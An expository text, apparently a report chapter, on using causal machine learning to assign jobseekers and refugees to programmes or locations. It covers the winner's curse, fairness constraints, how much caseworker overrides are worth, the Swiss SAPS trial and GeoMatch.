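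Athey and Wager trace this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who from 2004 judged rules by their *regret*, the gap between the average outcome under the chosen rule and under the best rule available. Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov later showed that an analyst can find nearly the best rule of a permitted kind without accurately estimating the treatment's effect on each person. This is plausible because choosing a tree with few questions requires only averages over large groups. Their strongest result required known odds of treatment, as in a lottery. Athey and Wager extended it to past decisions using doubly robust scores. Their upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the permitted rules' complexity and shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records.

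The guarantee compares the chosen rule only with other permitted rules, so a rule with no regret can still be poor if all the permitted rules are poor. The scores are also not always the best choice in practice. Bearth and colleagues built their trees on the predicted outcomes m1 and m0 alone, because Hatamyar and Kreif had found in *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) that such trees did better in several simulations.

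The analyst may also have to include characteristics in the models that the rule is not allowed to use. In the GAIN data, race and gender had to be in the models because they were related to both the chance of getting a place and later income. But the law did not allow an agency to allocate places by race or gender, and Athey and Wager's method lets the analyst leave them out of the rule.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

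Before adopting a rule, an agency will want to know how much it would improve on current practice. Adding up the predicted outcomes of the treatments the rule picks exaggerates the gain, a problem statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Suppose eight courses would each leave a client with ten months of work, and that each prediction is equally likely to be one month too high or one month too low. The highest prediction will almost always be eleven months, so the agency would expect nearly a month's gain from choosing that course, even though all eight have the same effect.

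Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that judging the rule with a second model fitted to different people is not enough, because two models of the same type tend to make the same mistakes. In one of their examples, the treatment can take any value from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises steadily to 10 at 0.9 and then falls to zero at 1. An analyst who fits a straight line through zero will predict a benefit of 9.5 at 1 and choose that value, although its true benefit is zero. Assigning the treatment by lottery and collecting unlimited data would not help, since every new sample would give the same line.

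Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, designing the simulation so that no rule could beat random placement. The usual method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60 per cent. The published gains from real refugee data came from the same method, and one team has since re-estimated its results without it. Bastani and colleagues then reviewed 55 papers in *Management Science* that claimed gains from data-driven decisions. In 53 of them, the claim rested on a model's predictions of what would have happened, and 35 used the same model to choose the decisions and to judge them.

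A sounder check uses people the analyst kept out of all the earlier steps, and counts only those who happened to receive what the rule would have assigned them. Suppose a lottery trained half of 1,000 such people, and the rule would train 400. About 200 of those 400 were trained, and about 300 of the other 600 were not. The outcomes of these 500 people show how the rule performs, without relying on predicted outcomes. Doubly robust scores make this check more precise, and when the lottery odds are known, their average is unbiased even if the outcome models are poor.

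The check needs a lot of data. With eight equally likely programmes, only about 125 of the 1,000 people would have received what the rule recommends. Bastani (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, suggests choosing a rule partly for its chances of passing such a check, which may mean accepting a smaller predicted gain. When the data come from past decisions, the analyst also has to estimate people's odds of getting each programme, and hidden reasons for those decisions can distort the result again. The check doesn't work if chance played no part in who got what. An agency that lets a fixed rule decide every case therefore can't compare that rule with alternatives later, unless it assigns some places by lottery.

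### Reassigning jobseekers in Flanders

Cockx and colleagues used their estimates to simulate what would have happened if the Flemish service had assigned people differently. The last column covers only the people whose assignment would have changed.

| Assignment | Share in short courses | Months in work, out of 30 | Change for people reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual assignments | 2.1% | 16.1 | – |
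| Lottery | 2.0% | 16.1 | +0.9% |
| Best programme for each, unlimited places | 97.3% | 19.4 | +21.9% |
| Existing places, largest gains first | 2.1% | 16.4 | +13.6% |
| Existing places, swapping pairs of people | 2.1% | 16.4 | +19.3% |
| Existing places, longest past unemployment first | 2.1% | 16.2 | +6.6% |
| Tree with three levels of questions, existing places | 2.0% | 16.3 | +15.0% |
| Tree with four levels, existing places | 2.1% | 16.4 | +14.6% |

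The actual assignments did no better than a lottery. Cockx and colleagues point out that the service judged its caseworkers by how many trainees found jobs, with targets such as 70 per cent within six months, rather than by how much the courses helped. The winner's curse does not affect this comparison, because nobody used the estimates to choose either assignment. But the method assumes that among people with the same records, those who got a course were no different from those who did not. If caseworkers used knowledge outside the records to tell which of two similar clients would benefit, the simulation would not capture this. The result shows only that they did not make good use of the recorded characteristics.

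The gain with unlimited places is the least believable figure. The estimates assume that a course has the same effect on a person however many others take it, which is reasonable when 2 per cent of jobseekers attend. If 97 per cent attended, they would compete for the same vacancies. The researchers also had no data on costs.

With the existing programme places, the average gain is small because only 6 per cent of people were in one of the three programmes. The gain is large for people whose assignment would change, but it is calculated from the forest's own predictions, so some of it may reflect the winner's curse.

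When there are too few places, someone has to decide who goes without. In the simulation, giving priority to people with the longest past unemployment produced only about a third of the improvement that swapping did for those reassigned. An agency may still prefer that priority out of concern for people who have struggled longest, and the simulation provides a rough estimate of how much improvement it would give up.

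The three-level tree assigns no programme to people aged 28 or under. Older people from eastern EU countries get a short vocational course if they have worked in Belgium for nine months or less in the past two years, and a long one otherwise. Older people from anywhere else get orientation training if they speak no Dutch, and no programme if they speak some. The rule achieves about 70 per cent of the improvement from swapping, counting both employment and unemployment. It explicitly uses country of birth, which Cockx and colleagues accept may be unlawful or politically unacceptable. They see this transparency as an advantage, because people can object to the rule and the analyst can then exclude the variable and run the search again.

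The tree with four levels splits people by whether they became unemployed in December 2014, the first month in the data. No future client could have done so, and the split probably reflects chance patterns in the records. Anyone who reads the tree can spot the problem, but the same pattern would be very hard to see inside a causal forest.

### The price of fairness and simplicity

Bearth and colleagues measured the loss from such constraints, using records of people registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. They wanted assignments that did not depend on sex or nationality. Because earnings and qualifications can be proxies for both, they replaced each person's age, past earnings and degree status with a rank within the person's own group. A foreign woman who earned more than 40 per cent of foreign women did gets the same earnings rank as a Swiss man who earned more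 than 40 per cent of Swiss men did.

The association in the last column (Cramér's V) ranges from 0, when a person's sex and nationality are unrelated to the programme they get, to 1, when sex and nationality determine it.

| Assignment | Months in work, out of 31 | Association with sex and nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Actual assignments | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best programme for each | 18.17 | 0.097 |
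| The same, adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree without sex and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

On these figures, using a readable tree reduces time in work by about 0.3 months per person, and making the tree fairer reduces it by almost nothing more. The true loss from using the tree may be smaller. Bearth and colleagues tested the rules on held-out people but judged the results by predicted outcomes, and errors can most inflate the results of the rule that picks the best-looking programme for each person.

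The last row suggests that the fairness constraints reduced the gain so little because the choice of course makes little difference. The fair tree improves on sending everyone to a computer course by about 0.01 months, or a few hours. Over 90 per cent of the apparent gain over the actual assignments comes from giving everybody a computer course, when in reality only about a quarter of people were in any programme. The researchers ignored limits on places to isolate the effect of the constraints, so their result is weak evidence of how much fairness would reduce the gain when places are scarce.

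The tree that left out sex and nationality treated the groups far more unequally than the caseworkers had. Adjusting it removed most of the difference, but the adjusted tree requires data on each person's sex and nationality because it applies different earnings thresholds to each group. As a result, two people with the same age, earnings and qualifications can get different courses, and an agency has to decide whether equal shares justify this.

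The averages also hide individual losses. Compared with the tree that omitted sex and nationality, the adjusted tree made about 5 per cent of people worse off and 5 per cent better off, by one to two months of work. Both groups were older and had earned less than the rest, so the adjustment mostly redistributed opportunities among people already in a weak position.

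## Where a human can enter the decision, and what an override changes

An agency that has chosen an assignment rule still has to decide what its caseworkers may do with the results. Suppose an office registers 1,000 jobseekers, the rule picks a treatment for each, and a caseworker needs half an hour to review a case properly. The table lists six arrangements. The first five run from the least caseworker discretion to the most, and the last combines the two extremes. The hours assume that 50 people appeal under the second arrangement and the office refers 200 cases under the last.

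| Arrangement | Who decides, and when | What the human has to go on | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic assignment | The rule, once the office has entered the person's data | Nobody looks at the case | 0 |
| Automatic assignment with appeal | The rule, then an official if the person objects | The file and the objection | 25 |
| Default with overrides | The rule, unless a caseworker steps in before enrolment and writes down why | The file, the rule's choice and what the client tells her | Up to 500, plus the writing |
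| Recommendation | The caseworker, after seeing the rule's choice | The same | 500 |
| Information only | The caseworker, after seeing estimates or selected facts but no suggested treatment | The file, the estimates and what the client tells her | 500 |
| Referral of uncertain cases | The rule in clear cases, a caseworker in the others before enrolment | In the referred cases, the file and what the client tells her | 100 |

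American states refer claimants to services in roughly the first way, while the Swiss caseworkers in the 2005 trial received recommendations.

Appeals take officials little time because the jobseeker does the first check, but they only catch errors that the jobseeker notices and objects to. A jobseeker who would have gained a great deal from a course may never learn that it existed, and one who appeals after being denied a place may have nothing to gain from it. The official also acts late, perhaps after the course has started.

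A caseworker can bring about the same results under a default as under a recommendation, but if she does nothing, a default enrols the client, whereas a recommendation has no effect. Having to write down a reason for an override discourages her from overriding when she only slightly disagrees, which saves time, but on a busy afternoon it may also deter her from an override she has good grounds for. *Discretion in the Loop*, a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites evidence from Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. An office that allows five minutes per case may therefore end up with something close to automatic assignment.

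If the office provides only information, it has to choose which facts to show. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that tells a person which facts to use and leaves the prediction to the person. The most informative facts are not always the best ones to show, because people may misread them. For example, a record of many short spells of unemployment might help predict a roofer's job prospects. If the spells reflect seasonal work but caseworkers take them as a sign of laziness, they may decide better with a less informative fact that they interpret correctly. A caseworker may also wonder why she was shown a particular fact. According to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), the best algorithm for people who consider why facts were selected is more complex, and may confuse those who take the facts at face value.

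Which clients an office refers to a caseworker depends on how it defines an uncertain case. Only about a third of the individual estimates for short courses in Flanders were statistically significant, so an office that referred everyone else would refer about two thirds of its clients. Statistical uncertainty is also a poor guide to where a human would help. A client's estimate may be uncertain because the records contain few people like him, but his caseworker has probably met even fewer. She can add more when clients with identical records differ in ways she can discover by talking to them.

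McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, study a milder form of referral. Their algorithm can recommend a treatment, recommend against it, or make no recommendation, and a human decides every case.

### The value of an override

Let R be the treatment the rule recommends for a person and D the treatment the person ends up with. The outcome is then Y(D), and under automatic assignment it would have been Y(R). Adding and subtracting Y(R) gives

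E[Y(D)] = E[Y(R)] + E[Y(D) − Y(R)]

McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a recommendation algorithm in the same way, into the result of applying its recommendations directly and the gain or loss from people's deviations. The last term is zero for everyone whose caseworker follows the recommendation, so only overrides contribute to it:

average outcome = outcome under the rule + share overridden × average of Y(D) − Y(R) among those overridden

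Suppose that following the rule in every case would raise the share of jobseekers in work by 10 percentage points compared with offering no programmes, and that caseworkers override it for 20 per cent of people. If an override raises the person's chance of work by 4 points on average, the total gain is 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 points. If it lowers that chance by 6 points, the total gain is 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 points. Among 1,000 jobseekers, 108 or 88 more people would be in work than with no programmes, compared with 100 more if caseworkers never overrode the rule.

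Losses from bad overrides can outweigh gains from good ones. If 100 overrides gain 4 points each and another 100 lose 6 points each, the average loss is one point per override and the total comes to 9.8. An office could therefore have many true stories of clients helped by an override and still do worse than if it had followed the rule.

When places are scarce, the average has to include both the person who loses a place and the person who gets it. Suppose a caseworker removes a man who would have worked two months less because of the course, and his place goes to someone who works one month more because of it. The two overrides together add three months of work, or 1.5 each. If she instead removes a woman who would have gained four months, and the same person takes the place, the two overrides together lose three months.

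To find this average, the office could allow overrides for a random half of its jobseekers and let the rule decide for the rest. If the result is 10.8 points for the first half and 10 for the second, and caseworkers overrode the rule for 20 per cent of the first half, the average override gained 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 points. This assumes that caseworkers affect their clients' chances only through the choice of treatment, and that neither half takes places from the other.

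Research on people working with algorithms gives some reason to expect a low figure. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues, who found 53 articles that reported the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with the algorithm's help did best in only 16 of them. A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combinations of human and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. These results don't show whether a caseworker who has met her clients would improve on the algorithm's decisions, because that depends on what she knows about them.

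### Knowing that someone is struggling

Write U for whatever a caseworker knows about a client that is not in the data. With both kinds of information, the expected effect of a course would be

τ*(x, u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, U = u]

The rule uses τ(x), the average of τ*(x, u) over everyone with the same record. Taking a client off the course is right when τ(x) is positive but τ*(x, u) is negative. So U must help predict the difference between the client's two potential outcomes. If U predicts only how hard the client will find it to get work, τ*(x, u) equals τ(x) and there is no reason to depart from the rule.

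In a hypothetical group of clients with identical records, half are going through a family crisis that only their caseworkers know about. The table shows the share of clients in work after a year in two scenarios.

| | Without the course | With the course, if the crisis only lowers prospects | With the course, if the crisis also disrupts attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family crisis | 30% | 40% | 26% |
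| No crisis | 60% | 70% | 84% |

In both versions the course raises the group's average from 45 to 55 per cent, so the office's data look the same and the rule recommends the course for everyone. If a caseworker excuses the clients in crisis from the course, their average falls by 10 percentage points in the first version and rises by 4 in the second. She knows in both versions that these clients are in crisis, but to choose correctly she also has to know how the crisis changes the effect of the course.

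A caseworker can also make the same mistake in the other direction, by giving a man a place because he is struggling and taking it from someone who seems likely to manage. If the course would raise his chance of work by 5 percentage points and the other person's by 12, the swap reduces the total gain by 7 percentage points. She has in effect gone back to profiling by risk, though with better information about it than the database contained.

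Some private information bears directly on how much a client will gain from the course. A caseworker can see without statistics that a client with a pending job offer, or with no childcare on course days, will gain little. The effect of motivation is harder to judge, because a very motivated client might get more out of the lessons or might find a job just as fast without them. A caseworker could only tell which from experience of many such clients.

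The caseworker also has to give her own knowledge the right weight. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues showing that people often combine their own judgement with an algorithm's recommendation, and so rely on the algorithm too much when their insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. She might give too little weight to the job offer, which should settle the case, and too much to a vague impression of the client's character.

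### Why experience teaches so little

Behncke and colleagues describe how caseworkers in Switzerland lose touch with many of their former clients. A caseworker usually knows whether a client left the register for a job, but often hears nothing about the client's later career. A client who loses the job may register at another office or return to a different caseworker, or may not register at all if he has no benefit left to claim. Many offices also move clients to a new caseworker after six or eight months to bring in fresh ideas, so the first caseworker often does not see the outcomes of her hardest cases.

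Even with perfect records, she would have too few clients to judge reliably whether a course works. Suppose that each year she sends 30 clients on a course and keeps 30 similar clients off it, chosen by coin toss, and that the course raises the chance of finding work from 50 to 60 per cent. In about one year in four, the trained group would do no better than the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, she would need nearly 400 clients in each group, or about 13 years' worth. Learning which kinds of client gain most would take far longer, because she would have to divide the same clients into smaller groups.

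Caseworkers don't assign clients to courses at random. If a caseworker picks the clients she thinks most promising, they will probably do well whether or not the course helped, and she will take their success as confirmation of her judgement. Published evaluations don't help much with individual clients either, since they tend to report effects for broad groups such as men and women or young and old.

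Behncke and colleagues cite several studies that are consistent with this. Bell and Orr (2002) found that caseworkers did not systematically choose the people who would benefit most from a programme. In two studies of Swiss data, caseworkers seemed to do no better than random allocation. These findings cover all of the caseworkers' choices, and overrides might be better, because a caseworker who overrides sparingly can do so only in cases where she knows something decisive.

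### Letting the affected person choose

A jobseeker knows more about his own circumstances than his caseworker does, so the office could let him decide. *Choosing Who Chooses* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with Japan's environment ministry that tested when it is worth giving people such a choice. The treatment was a rebate for using less electricity. For one week in August 2020, participating households received 100 yen for each kilowatt-hour their afternoon use fell below their July average. The researchers randomly assigned 1,486 households to join the programme, 1,577 to stay out of it and 807 to choose for themselves. About 37 per cent of those with a choice joined.

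The planner in this study wants the largest benefit to society, meaning the savings from lower demand minus an administrative cost of about 291 yen per household. Some households would join for the money and save too little to cover that cost. For households with given characteristics, the best arrangement depends on two averages:

- Choice is better than keeping everyone out if the households that would join produce a net benefit.
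- Choice is better than enrolling everyone if the households that would decline would have produced a net loss.

When both conditions hold, people sort themselves as the planner would have wished. It is better to enrol everyone if even the decliners would have produced a benefit, and nobody if even the joiners produce a loss. The three random groups provide estimates of both averages. The average effect on joiners is the difference in average outcomes between the households with a choice and those kept out, divided by the share who joined, as in the calculation for overrides.

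Ida and colleagues used a decision tree that enrolled 31 per cent of households, excluded 24 per cent and gave 45 per cent a choice. The estimated gain, adjusted to reduce the winner's curse, was more than double that of the best rule without any choice. An earlier version of the study, *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021), reported shares of 37, 19 and 44 per cent from the same experiment, so the exact boundaries seem to depend on how the analysts set up the problem. *Selection on Welfare Gains* reports a similar pattern for electricity plans, where the consumers who responded most to prices, and so produced larger gains, were more likely to choose a plan with changing prices.

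Free choice is harder to justify in an employment office. The rebate could not cost a household money, and a household that declined it lost nothing it already had. A jobseeker on benefit may turn down a course that would get him into work sooner because he would rather not attend, and the insurance fund bears part of the cost. Behncke and colleagues give this as a reason an office may not be able to leave the choice to the client. The objection is weaker when the programmes seem about equally good. The Swiss system marked a set of best programmes for each person that could not be distinguished using the data, and for some people the set contained several programmes or all of them. An office could let a jobseeker choose within that set and expect to lose little.

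The two conditions also apply to caseworkers. For clients of a given kind, a caseworker's discretion beats automatic enrolment if the course would on average harm the people she would leave out, and it beats automatic exclusion if the course would on average help the people she would enrol. An office that ran the three-way experiment with its caseworkers might find, for instance, that it should automate the decision for young clients with short records and leave it to the caseworker for older clients with health problems.

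### Recommendations change the odds of treatment

When a caseworker makes the decision, the algorithm affects jobseekers only by influencing her choice. *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Zhou, NeurIPS 2023) compares a recommendation to an *encouragement*, as in a medical trial where doctors can prescribe a drug but cannot make patients take it. A recommendation changes the chance that someone receives the treatment, and the treatment then affects the outcome.

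Let p1(x) be the chance that a client with characteristics x ends up on the course if the algorithm recommends it, and p0(x) the chance if it doesn't. If the recommendation has no other effect on the client, it is worth

[p1(x) − p0(x)] × τ(x)

Suppose the course raises the chance of work by 10 percentage points for older clients and 6 for younger ones. Caseworkers rarely change their minds about older clients, so a recommendation raises an older client's chance of enrolment only from 30 to 50 per cent, but a younger client's from 20 to 70 per cent. A recommendation therefore raises the chance of work by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for an older client and 0.5 × 6 = 3 points for a younger one. If caseworkers will look at only 100 recommendations, the office should make them for younger clients, although a rule that assigned places directly would put older clients first.

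Which clients the office should favor depends on whether places or recommendations are limited. If it can make any number of recommendations but has only 100 extra places to fill, it does better to recommend older clients. Filling the places with them would take 500 recommendations and produce 10 extra jobs, while filling them with younger clients would take only 200 recommendations but produce 6 extra jobs. If neither places nor recommendations are limited, and caseworkers never respond to a recommendation by doing the opposite, the best recommendation is the treatment with the better expected outcome.

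Differences in how people respond to recommendations also matter for fairness. If the algorithm recommends the course to 40 per cent of each language group, and caseworkers enrol 80 per cent of those recommended in the majority but only 50 per cent in the minority, then 32 per cent of the majority and 20 per cent of the minority get places this way. An audit of the recommendations alone would miss this gap. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore proposes measuring fairness by who receives the treatment, and examining separately how people respond to recommendations and how much the treatment helps them. The paper's case study of reminders to renew American food assistance found that targeting the reminders without regard to fairness could produce large gaps in access, because the nonwhite recipients who responded to a reminder were less often those who would benefit most.

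These calculations rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that people will respond to new recommendations as they did to old ones, which Zhou considers suitable mainly for small changes to an existing system. A caseworker may well stop following recommendations if she discovers that the office recommends courses for the clients she is easiest to persuade about, rather than those who need them most. The second assumption is that among clients with the same recorded characteristics and the same recommendation, those whom caseworkers enrol do not differ from the rest in ways that affect their outcomes. This rules out the possibility that caseworkers use unrecorded information about how much a course would help a client, which is what makes overrides useful.

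McLaughlin and Spiess allow for private information and assume that a recommendation can move a person only towards the recommended action, never away from it. A recommendation then changes the decision only when the human would otherwise have done something else and is willing to comply. Recommending a language course for a client has no effect if the caseworker was already going to send them on one. The designer should therefore look for cases where caseworkers tend to go wrong and will take advice. The best algorithm for this may differ from the one that would make the best decisions alone.

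In an online experiment, each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with the help of one of several algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow algorithmic advice selectively, so that it affects only the cases they are unsure about. They did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm did alone. Because the decisions were imaginary, the experiment shows that such a design can work, but not how often it would work in an office.

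An office would first have to learn when its caseworkers follow the algorithm's recommendations. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is generally unknown, but shows that even an upper limit on how often people deviate can rule out some recommendations. If the office only has records of decisions made without the algorithm, it has to make assumptions about compliance. Randomly varying the recommendations would let it measure their effect directly, including whatever the caseworkers contribute.

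### When caseworkers want something else

So far we have judged overrides by the outcome built into the rule, but caseworkers may be aiming at something different. Economists call it an *agency problem* when a government relies on agents with their own aims and information to carry out its policy. Many of the Swiss caseworkers, for instance, put other goals ahead of the rapid return to work that the law favours. Behncke and colleagues add that caseworkers probably care less than taxpayers about the cost of programmes, and that liking or disliking a client may unconsciously influence what they do. Caseworkers and offices also differ greatly in their use of sanctions, even though the law specifies in some detail when to apply them.

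Suppose a caseworker sends a woman on a long course that leads to better work after two years, instead of a shorter one that would get her into a job within months. If the outcome Y is months in work over the next year, this override counts as a loss. The caseworker would call it a success, and the client might too. The value the formula gives the override depends on the office's choice of Y, so two people can agree on every fact in the case and still disagree about whether discretion is worthwhile.

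Automatic assignment applies one aim to every client, so caseworkers' differing aims have no effect. Full discretion lets caseworkers act on their own aims, including ones a legislature would reject. It is hard to use caseworkers' private knowledge without also admitting their private aims, since both reach the decision through the same override. Written reasons help a little to separate the two. "She has no childcare on Tuesdays" is a claim about whether the course will work, and the office could start recording childcare. "She needs time to find something she likes" is an objection to the goal, and should go to whoever set it. However, caseworkers who know which reasons the office accepts can learn to give those.

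Behncke and colleagues argue that caseworkers with full discretion and no incentive to use a statistical system may ignore or sabotage it, so it does nothing about the agency problem. Under tight control, however, the office loses their knowledge and goodwill, and even the prospect of such control can provoke resistance. The Canadian government developed a system between 1994 and 1999 that would have left staff full discretion, but front-line caseworkers saw it as a threat to their jobs. No office ever used it, because of their resistance and worries about data security, and the database behind it was deleted in 2002.

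## Trials in job centres and refugee placement

Swiss caseworkers seemed to leave plenty of room for an algorithm to improve on their choices. Studies by Frölich, Lechner and Steiger in 2003 and by Lechner and Smith in 2007 found that caseworkers did no better than random allocation. Behncke and colleagues note that both studies also found signs that the same programme helped some jobseekers more than others.

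To make the comparison exact, let D be the programme a client gets and P(D = r) the share of clients who get programme r. Caseworkers' choices then add

E[Y(D)] − Σ_r P(D = r) × E[Y(r)]

The first term is the average outcome under the caseworkers' choices, and the sum is the average outcome if the office had given out the same places by lottery. Suppose half of the clients would gain two months of work from a computer course and nothing from a language course, and the reverse is true for the other half. Each course has places for half of the clients. A perfect match gains two months per client, and a lottery gains one on average. If caseworkers do no better than the lottery, their clients still gain an average of one month from the courses, but the caseworkers' judgement about who should take which course adds nothing to that gain.

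The Flemish simulation by Cockx, Lechner and Bollens later gave the same result in another country. Lechner co-authored all three studies, and all three compare clients only on what the records contain, so they are less independent than they look. They also measure only employment, which was not every caseworker's main aim.

### Advice that Swiss caseworkers ignored

The Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs piloted a targeting system, Statistically Assisted Programme Selection (SAPS), in 21 employment offices in five regions. The trial ran from May or June to December 2005. In each office, the researchers randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers access to the system (146 had it and 137 did not). They randomised caseworkers rather than jobseekers because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients might apply what she learned to the others. Before randomising, they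 excluded caseworkers who refused to take part, so the trial started with the more willing ones.

The predictions drew on records of 460,442 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003, including up to eleven years of their employment history. A caseworker could log in and see how many months of stable work to expect for a client over the next year under each option. Behncke and colleagues give this example:

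| Option | Expected months of stable work |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer course | 6.1 |
| Further training in the client's occupation | 5.7 |
| Language course | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job-search or personality course | 2.7 |

The screen showed the statistically best options in green and the worst in red. For this client, the green options were the computer course and no programme at all. Caseworkers received a one-hour introduction and advice to choose a green option, slightly favouring the one with the highest figure.

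Caseworkers with access to the predictions looked them up at least once for only 37 per cent of their jobseekers. Of the 142 caseworkers who had clients during the trial, 21 never looked at any predictions, and the most active looked them up for 83 per cent of clients. In Geneva caseworkers hardly ever opened the system, and the researchers left the region out of most of their analysis. Caseworkers' interest also declined as the trial went on.

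The researchers calculated the same predictions for the clients of caseworkers without access, to see how often choices and recommendations would have matched anyway. In both groups, over the next 90 days, caseworkers chose the option with the highest prediction for 12 per cent of jobseekers and an option within the best set for 29 per cent.

An average over all clients could hide an effect on the minority whose predictions caseworkers had read. Dividing the difference between the groups by the share affected, as was done earlier for overrides, can estimate this effect if access made no difference to the other clients. If reading a prediction had made a match 10 percentage points more likely, the group with access would have matched 3.7 points more often overall. The actual difference was about zero. Behncke and colleagues also made this calculation for each region and found only one statistically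 significant effect on choices in the first 90 days, which was negative. To allow for caseworkers who took the advice late, they also counted matches with any of the first three programmes up to the end of 2006. This changed the results little, apart from an unstable sign of an increase in Zurich.

Caseworkers without access to the system chose very differently from what it recommended, so Behncke and colleagues rule out the explanation that caseworkers ignored it because it told them to do what they were already doing. Two explanations remain, which the trial could not separate. Caseworkers may have trusted their own judgement more, or they may not have wanted to cooperate with a tool that could threaten their autonomy if the government later made it binding.

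The recommendations themselves may have put some caseworkers off. The system ignored what programmes cost and did not count jobs that lasted less than three months, so caseworkers who sent only about a third of jobseekers on a programme may have thought it recommended programmes too often. Some figures may also have looked implausible. In the example, a job-search course cuts expected work from 6.7 months to 2.7, which a caseworker who had sent many clients on such courses might reasonably have doubted. An hour's introduction gave her little chance to find out where the number came from.

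J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, concludes in its summary *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* that caseworkers' discretion may hinder the potential of targeting systems. But the trial could not show that this system had any potential, because both groups of jobseekers got much the same programmes. Caseworkers chose something other than the top recommendation for 88 per cent of jobseekers, and comparing the two groups' later employment cannot show whether those jobseekers would have done better or worse if caseworkers had followed it.

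The trial is good evidence about optional advice that caseworkers had no incentive to read. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying bonuses to caseworkers who comply during a pilot, so that researchers can measure what the recommendations achieve. That would probably work, but it would also reward a caseworker for sending a jobseeker on a course even when she knows he has a job offer. The pilot would then measure the effect of something close to automatic assignment, and researchers would need a second trial to measure what caseworkers' discretion adds.

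### Automatic referral and abandoned systems

The American profiling system, Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services (WPRS), avoids ignored advice by leaving caseworkers out of the referral. Estimates of its effect on time spent on benefits vary. Behncke and colleagues cite one evaluation based on state records that found reductions of up to half a week, compared with 2.2 weeks in the Kentucky lotteries. The lottery estimate is more trustworthy, but it applies only to claimants at the margin of selection in one state.

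The Kentucky experiment also tested something different from the Swiss one. It measured how the requirement affected the people in the lotteries, but did not test whether a caseworker would have made a better selection.

A pilot in Michigan came closer to testing an assignment rule by referring some welfare recipients to employment services according to a statistical rule and others at random. An evaluation by Eberts (2002) suggested that targeting improved recipients' success in finding work, at a reasonable cost. If caseworkers do no better than chance, a rule that outperforms random referral should also outperform them.

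Two other North American systems were meant to advise caseworkers, but neither produced evidence on whether its advice was good. Georgia's system showed staff which sequence of activities had most often led similar clients to a job. Two career centres tried it, but the state soon dropped it without an evaluation. It had been introduced during a recession, when benefit claims were surging and a change of computer systems was slowing even simple tasks. The senior official who had championed it then left the agency. Canada's Service and Outcome Measurement System (SOMS), which caseworkers resisted, was also badly timed. The ministry was about to reorganise, which added to caseworkers' fears for their jobs.

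### How GeoMatch recommends a place to live

Refugee agencies make a similar choice, with towns in place of courses. Researchers at the Immigration Policy Lab, based at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed GeoMatch to recommend where newly arrived refugees should settle. The method has four steps:

1. For each location, a machine-learning model uses the records of earlier arrivals to relate characteristics such as age, education and language to whether people found work there.
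2. The models predict each new arrival's chance of finding work in every location.
3. The computer combines the predictions for a family into the chance that at least one member finds work. If two adults have chances of 40 and 20 per cent, and these are independent, the family's figure is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52 per cent.
4. The computer looks for the placements that give the highest total across all families without exceeding any location's quota.

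The models estimate a potential outcome for every location, so this is targeting rather than profiling. Because of the quotas, a family may not get its own best location. For example, if two families arrive with the same best region and each region has room for one, one family has to go elsewhere.

| | Chance of work in the north | Chance of work in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 50% | 60% |
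| Family B | 20% | 55% |

The expected number of families in work is 0.80 if A goes south and B goes north, and 1.05 if they swap, so GeoMatch would recommend the second assignment. A placement officer who overrode this to send A south, and so B north, would raise A's chance of work by 10 percentage points and lower B's by 35.

When a placement officer overrides GeoMatch and sends a family to a different place, the family that loses that place may not have arrived yet. Agencies place families as they arrive, so GeoMatch simulates future arrivals from past records and estimates how much each place would benefit them. The officer therefore cannot see who would be worse off because of the override. An override is easier to judge in a job centre, where the next person on the list is already a client.

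### Pilots in three countries

The Swiss pilot is the most rigorous of these trials. Switzerland has traditionally distributed asylum seekers among its 26 cantons to balance the population, without seeking the best economic fit. *Using Machine Learning To Help Refugees Succeed* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, which helped fund GeoMatch, reports that the government has been testing the tool in a randomised trial since 2020. Placement officers receive a recommendation for roughly half of the asylum seekers in the pilot and decide whether to follow it. The other half go through the usual procedure. The recommendations do not change how many people each canton takes.

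The trial measures the effect of giving officers recommendations, so its result will depend on how often officers follow them. If they ignore the recommendations, as the caseworkers did in 2005, the trial will find no effect, even if the algorithm is excellent.

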